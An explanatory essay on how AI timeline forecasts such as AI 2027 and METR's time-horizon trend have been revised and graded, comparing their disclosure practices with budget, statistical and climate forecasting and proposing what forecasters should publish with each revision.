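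*AI 2027* also overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025, because it was written before METR published its experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. AI Futures Project later said that AI's help had reached roughly the level assumed for early 2025 only by late 2025. If the scenario had the speedup rising from 1.2 to 1.4 over the year, and it actually rose from 1.05 to 1.2, then the speedup ended the year at the scenario's starting level but grew three quarters as much as predicted.

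By August the project had dropped the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 compute, and it was estimating AI's help with research separately for public and internal models. Dropping the benchmarks probably raised the forecast's score, because SWE-bench had been one of the slowest measures. In the scenario, SWE-bench performance rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it actually reached 74.5%. Dropping the compute predictions, which were mostly on pace, would tend to lower the score.

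Progress may also have sped up. If the pace averaged 0.65 over the nine months to December 2025 and 0.8 over the 16 months to July 2026, it must have averaged about 1 from January to July 2026. This is plausible, since AI Futures Project reported in April that agentic coding had recently advanced faster than it expected. But the August range covers different choices of metrics and averages, and two of the averages from the first grading, 75% and 84%, fall inside it. The published figures therefore don't establish that the pace rose. Anyone could test this by applying the August list to the project's public spreadsheet of earlier results.

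The grade also affected forecasts. In April the project calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in 2028 at a 65% pace, and in August that it would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace. Part of that difference may come from how the pace was converted into a date. In the first grading, the scenario's takeoff would start in late 2027 at a 65% pace, or in mid-2028 with an allowance for slower growth in compute and staff. The August date fits the calculation without the allowance.

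### Company records as the yardstick

In November, the writer Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that forecasters should stop relying on benchmarks now that AI companies publish data on real work. Naam calculated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and those in the original *AI 2027* forecast are more than 100 times as long.

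Both sides of the comparison are partly estimates. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. The benchmark figure implies an 80% horizon of almost nine hours (33 times 16 minutes), but the longest measured one that Naam shows is four hours. The rest comes from a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch index.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), first published in September, uses an AI classifier to judge whether an agent succeeded and to estimate how long the task would have taken a person. It leaves out uncertain outcomes. METR's tasks are tidier, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than the people METR measures, who are new to each project. The same piece of work could therefore count as ten hours at METR and one hour at OpenAI.

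The choice of success rate matters as much. OpenAI's November update gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. The last two rows below come from running METR's curve through each month's two rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
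| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 131 days on TH1.1, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Naam's claim that real progress is far slower than the forecasts therefore fits the 80% figures much better than the 50% ones. The 80% values are less certain because they lie well outside the range of the two rates. Failures unrelated to task length could also hold them down. If one request in ten is impossible as written, an agent has to solve 89% of the others to succeed on 80% overall.

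Success rates in company records also depend on what people ask AI to do. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for serving models. The company warned that staff may change what they delegate as models improve, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own"). Suppose agents solve 80% of easy requests and 30% of hard ones, and 20% of requests are hard. The overall success rate is 70%. If better agents solve 85% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones, but 60% of requests are now hard, the overall rate falls to 58%.

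Internal data also don't all agree. Naam uses little from Anthropic because it has published less detail, but METR's study of Anthropic found faster progress. Internal evidence also varies in quality. According to Infobae, Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR considered very weak evidence. Companies' methods can change too, as OpenAI's did between September and November.

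Naam's data measure a different quantity from METR's scale, so they can't show that a forecast on that scale was wrong by a factor of 100. They are more relevant to the next step in such a forecast, the inference from a long horizon on tidy tasks to AI that can do a researcher's job. A forecaster who accepts Naam's figures can keep the METR trend but require a much longer horizon before counting AI research as automated.

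## What forecasters should publish with a revision

Budget offices, statistical agencies and climate scientists had to explain their revisions long before anyone published AI timelines. AI forecasters can copy most of what they need from these fields and learn from their mistakes.

### A bridge table for the UK budget

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts the British government's finances independently of ministers. In March 2026 it expected the government to borrow £63.4 billion in the financial year 2029–30. In October, the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) raised this to £73.8 billion and included a bridge table, which shows how much each cause contributed to the change from the old forecast to the new one.

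| Government borrowing in 2029–30 | £ billion |
|---|---|
| **March forecast** | **63.4** |
| Debt interest | +12.0 |
| Welfare | +7.8 |
| Capital spending | +5.1 |
| Other spending | +5.1 |
| Income tax and National Insurance | −11.9 |
| Onshore corporation tax | −6.2 |
| Other receipts | +1.1 |
| Direct effects of new policies | −4.1 |
| Indirect effects of new policies | +1.4 |
| **October forecast** | **73.8** |

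(The lines add up to 73.7 because of rounding.)

The forecast rose by only £10.4 billion, but before counting new policies, higher spending added £29.9 billion and higher receipts subtracted £16.9 billion. Inflation partly explains both, because it raises benefits as well as taxable wages and profits. Another table splits the £12.0 billion of extra debt interest into £5.8 billion from the Bank of England's interest rate, £5.0 billion from rates on government bonds, £1.1 billion from inflation and £0.1 billion from everything else.

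The OBR can calculate the policy lines because it completes a forecast without the new policies before adding them. It finished the forecast without them on 18 September and the final one on 22 October. As long as it adds the policies second, any interaction between them and the economy counts as an effect of policy.

The OBR also reports how large its revisions usually are. Since the pandemic, it has changed its borrowing forecast for the third year ahead by £18 billion on average before counting new policies, so October's £13.0 billion revision was unremarkable. AI forecasters could publish the same statistic. Based on AI Futures Project's forecast history and its April update, Kokotajlo revised his median forecast for AGI four times between April 2025 and April 2026, by about a year on average, so a next revision of only two or three months would mean little.

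AI forecasters should not copy this table exactly, because it has no line for changes in forecasting methods. The OBR discusses such changes with the government departments that prepare the detailed forecasts, but it mixes the effects of those changes into the table's spending and receipts lines.

### What "technical" means in the US budget

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects federal deficits on the assumption that current laws stay in place. Its director, Swagel (2026), in *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, told a Senate subcommittee in March that the projected deficit for 2026–2035 had grown from $21.8 trillion to $23.1 trillion since January 2025. CBO sorts the causes of such changes into three classes: new laws, a new economic forecast, and everything else, which it calls "technical". CRFB's *The February 2026 CBO Baseline* (2026), from a think tank that campaigns for lower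 deficits, gives the details:

| Class | Change in deficit, $ billion | Largest items |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative | +3,427 | Lower revenue, mainly from tax cuts (+4,867); lower spending (−2,182) |
| Economic | +704 | Higher interest costs (+938) |
| Technical | −2,747 | Higher revenue, mainly from tariffs (−4,246); higher spending, mainly on health care and veterans (+1,968) |

The largest item in CBO's "technical" revisions is revenue from new tariffs, one of the biggest policy changes of the year. The Peterson Foundation's *National Debt Outlook Gets Worse as Interest Costs Exceed $1 Trillion Annually* points out that CBO's rules count tariff revenue as technical. The tariffs came from the president and not from a new law, so they don't fit the legislative class. A reader could easily take "technical" to mean that CBO had changed its methods.

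CBO also breaks down the same revision by policy. Including effects on the economy and on interest payments, the 2025 tax and spending act added $4.7 trillion, immigration measures added $0.5 trillion and tariffs saved $3.0 trillion. The act's total is larger than that of the whole legislative class, partly because that class also contains savings from the end of emergency spending. Both breakdowns are correct, but mixing lines from the two would count some effects twice.

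A bridge table breaks down the change between two forecasts by cause. AI forecasters could mistakenly include a line called "new METR data", which might reflect better AI models, new tasks or a corrected curve fit. The table needs a separate line for each of these, or at least a note that nobody has separated their effects.

CBO is better at showing what evidence it used. The February projections reflect trade policy as of 20 November 2025, the economy as of 3 December and budget laws as of 14 January 2026. Readers can therefore tell that later events, such as the Supreme Court's ruling on tariffs, did not affect the projections. AI forecasts need a date for each input too, because a forecasting model can combine this month's test results with last year's computing projections.

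The period covered also matters. CBO's *Outlook for the Budget and the Economy* reports that changes in trade policy up to 31 July 2026 will add $0.9 trillion to deficits over 2027–2036. This cannot be subtracted from the earlier $3.0 trillion saving, which covers 2026–2035. When CBO compares its own baselines, it uses the same ten years for both.

CBO's way of grading old projections would suit AI forecasts that assume no slowdown. CBO (2026) compared its projections from June 2024 and January 2025 with the actual budget for fiscal year 2025, after removing the estimated effects of laws passed since each projection. If governments slow AI development in 2027, graders could likewise estimate the delay and adjust for it before deciding whether a forecast was wrong. Forecasters should say now what would count as a slowdown, because afterward they will be tempted to blame one for any miss.

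### GDP vintages and carbon budgets

Economists also have to know which version of a statistic a forecaster could see. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs an archive, ALFRED, that shows many economic series as they stood on past dates. The first official estimate, in January 2009, was that US GDP had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. By July 2011 the official figure was 8.9%. A forecast of a 4% contraction would have looked accurate in 2009 but badly wrong in 2011. Testing a forecasting method on the 2008 crisis with today's data also gives it information that nobody had then.

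Climate scientists had a similar problem with the remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit with a given chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated it at 580 billion tonnes for a 50% chance, counting from the start of 2018. Its 2021 report gave 500 billion tonnes, counting from the start of 2020. People emitted roughly 84 billion tonnes in those two years, which would have lowered the old estimate to about 496 billion, so new evidence and methods barely changed the result.

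The published budget for a two-in-three chance fell from 420 to 400 billion tonnes. The old estimate would have fallen to 336 billion, so the like-for-like budget had grown by about 64 billion. The IPCC made this kind of adjustment itself and concluded that its estimates were similar to those of 2018, and larger than those in its previous full assessment because of better methods.

The 2018 report also gave a figure of 770 billion tonnes for the 50% chance, based on a different measure of global temperature. Because the report included both figures, readers could see how the choice of measure affected the estimate before the next revision came out.

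### Eight things to publish

These cases and the earlier AI examples suggest a short list.

| What to publish | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The milestone's exact wording and conditions, with a version number | Readers mistake a switch from one event to another for a change of mind |
| The same summary numbers every time: the median, the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the probability by one fixed date | Journalists compare a most likely year with a median, as several did in January 2026 |
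| Every past version, unaltered, with the cut-off dates of its evidence | A later edit changes what an old forecast seems to have assumed |
| A parallel run for each change of method | News and a change of method cancel out, and readers conclude that nothing happened |
| A bridge table, in years or percentage points | Readers attribute the whole revision to its best-known cause |
| The old and new series separately, before any stitched series | A jump where the series join looks like a change in the pace of AI |
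| Code and anonymous individual answers or test results | Mistakes go unnoticed, and nobody can try another aggregation rule |
| A dated log of corrections, with the size of each | Two people use different numbers under the same name |

Vintages and parallel runs are the most urgent to publish, because forecasters may not be able to produce them later. An outsider who has both can often build the bridge table years afterward.

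The two series should appear separately so that readers can check whether the new method produced the result. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post about METR's January release, puts the current growth of time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. METR also published the trend on the old tasks, and its doubling time of 109 days since 2024 also works out to tenfold a year, so the new tasks don't explain the rate.

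Forecasters can still put old forecasts on a common scale if they label the result. The OBR's chart of its successive borrowing forecasts divides each forecast, in pounds, by the same up-to-date GDP series, so revisions to GDP can't make one old forecast look more optimistic than another. The original reports still show the percentages published at the time.

CBO (2026) plans to publish more source code, modelling tools and technical documentation this year, partly to let people see how its estimates would change under different policies or conditions. AI forecasters have another reason to publish their code, since outsiders found several of the mistakes in their models.

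### How AI forecasters compare

| Practice | METR | AI Futures Project | AI Impacts surveys | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording and versions | Numbered test suites | Clear definitions, but two changes of headline milestone since April 2025 | Nearly identical questions each round | Written criteria, but a changed title on one question |
| Same summary numbers | 50% and 80% horizons | Medians in April and August, "likely" in 2027 in November's summary | 50% dates for tasks and occupations | Median and quartiles |
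| Vintages | Original results still online | Dated copies of forecasts, but overwritten supplementary materials | Separate results for each round | Stores every entry, but can redraw old graphs under a new rule |
| Parallel runs | Five models on old and new software in January | Existing model on new evidence in November | 2022 answers recalculated with 2023 code | Two combined forecasts for years |
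| Bridge table | Old and new horizons side by side, no split for the doubling time | Sizes in December 2025, mostly reasons alone since | Separate checks of sample and code | None |
| Separate series | Yes, with a label on the stitched trend | One chart combines several milestones, with a list of sources | Yes | Not when a new rule redraws the graph |
| Code and data | Code and results public, most tasks private | Public model with adjustable settings | Enough data for outsiders to recalculate results | Published formula for combining forecasts |

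METR's January release is the closest of these to an official revision. METR compared the old and new estimates, explained why it had not remeasured every model, and put the data for both versions in a public repository.

METR's March correction was less clear. In its dated log, METR said only that it had fixed a regularization mistake that affected its measurements. It gave the size of the effect in a post 17 days later, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR also kept the name TH1.1 for the corrected values, although a new name such as TH1.1.1 would have distinguished them from the original ones.

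CBO's log is more informative. CBO (2026) lists four dates in February and March when it reposted its budget outlook or the accompanying data. It says the corrections posted on 26 February and 4 March did not affect any numbers in the report, so people who had used only the report could ignore them.

The AI Futures Project explains its reasoning at length, but it doesn't always say how much each change mattered. In December 2025 it said how many years each main cause contributed to the delay in its forecast. In April it listed four reasons but didn't say how much each one mattered. In August it charted the effect of one change, the simulation of AI training runs, separately for Kokotajlo's and Lifland's parameters. It could have used the same model to chart the effects of the other changes.

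The project is good at keeping old forecasts. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues linked to a saved copy of Kokotajlo's forecast from 16 August, so readers can check what he believed before METR's report. The project should also save and link to old versions of its supplementary materials.

Metaculus could report the change in the overall median between two dates alongside the change in the median among people who entered or confirmed a forecast near both dates. This would separate changes of mind from changes in who takes part, and it would be easy to add because Metaculus stores every entry.

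### When the ideal is impossible

Before a company withdraws an old AI model, testers should run it on draft tasks. They can also keep a few models with downloadable weights as permanent reference points, since no company can withdraw a saved copy. METR's log already includes several, such as DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. These models are weaker than the best closed models, and METR needs a hosting provider that runs them correctly and doesn't keep its private tasks. If a model is no longer available, testers can still apply a new scoring rule to its saved transcripts, but they can't run it on new tasks.

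Parallel runs also take time and money. METR makes six attempts at each task, or about a thousand runs in all, and a full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Repeated attempts at a task mostly have the same result, so making two per task instead of six would cut the number of runs by two thirds but lose much less than two thirds of the information. Three or four models of different ability would be enough to show whether new tasks favor stronger models.

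A rough calculation is better than none. When the OBR wanted an early view of October's budget policies, it used its internal "ready reckoners", or rules of thumb, instead of asking government departments for full forecasts. Similarly, a forecaster who quadruples the time horizon required for a milestone can report that the change adds two doublings, or about nine months at the current rate, without rerunning a large model.

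AI Impacts deliberately repeated a mistake when it kept the 40-year question it had originally asked by accident. Forecasters who worry that keeping a method fixed means repeating its mistakes can publish the old method's result without endorsing it. They can make the corrected number the headline and show the old one below it for a single round. For a coding error, they can do better by recalculating every past result from the raw data, as long as they also keep the numbers people originally saw. A badly worded survey question is harder to fix and needs a round with both wordings.

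Private tests are the hardest case. If METR published its tasks, AI companies could train on them, deliberately or not, and the scores would lose their meaning. Testers can instead publish each task's result under an ID number, with its human completion time and general type, and release the tasks after retiring them. They can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each version of the suite, which is a short code calculated from the files that would almost certainly change if even one character did. An auditor who later sees the tasks can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has altered them.

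None of this helps much when a company withholds the results themselves, as Anthropic did with the most important evidence in METR's November report. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. That reason weakens with time, so the company could commit to releasing the numbers after a year. It could also publish them now as an index, with the first value set to 100, to show the pace of change without revealing the underlying quantities.

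Until then, readers have to rely on METR. Mother Jones reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic, because it depends on the company's cooperation for access. The OBR also depends on the government it assesses for data. It publishes a log of its substantive contact with ministers and their advisers, including a list of the advisers and officials who received a near-final draft. METR and Anthropic could publish a similar log that includes the changes and redactions Anthropic asked for.

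### If all you have is two headlines

Most readers will see one headline about an AI forecast and, some months later, another giving a different date, but they will never see a bridge table. A few checks are usually enough to avoid the worst mistakes.

1. Find the event, the conditions and the type of number behind each headline. If the article doesn't give them, look on the forecaster's own page.
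2. If the events differ, work out which is harder. An earlier date for a harder event means the forecast really moved earlier, and a later date for an easier event means it really moved later. In the other two cases, the headlines alone can't show the direction. This works only if the conditions and the type of number are the same.
3. Look for an older forecast that matches the new one more closely. It often exists but never made the news.
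4. Check whether the respondents, tests or model changed in between, and look for any result from the old method on the new evidence.
5. Compare what is left with the forecaster's usual revisions.

If step 4 turns up nothing, the honest conclusion is that the forecast moved for unknown reasons.

A January 2026 headline reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, and a November headline reported that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 after all. The expert was Kokotajlo, whose median in January for an Automated Coder was late 2029. In November, he and his colleagues thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027. Because that is a harder milestone, his forecast seems to have moved at least two years earlier. But the November forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, and the January one may not have.

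The August forecast is a better match because it covers the same milestone under nearly the same condition. It gave a 50% chance before 2029, so Kokotajlo's median moved at least a year earlier in three months. Even this minimum is as large as his average revision over the previous year. The parallel run in November suggests that most of this move was a response to news.
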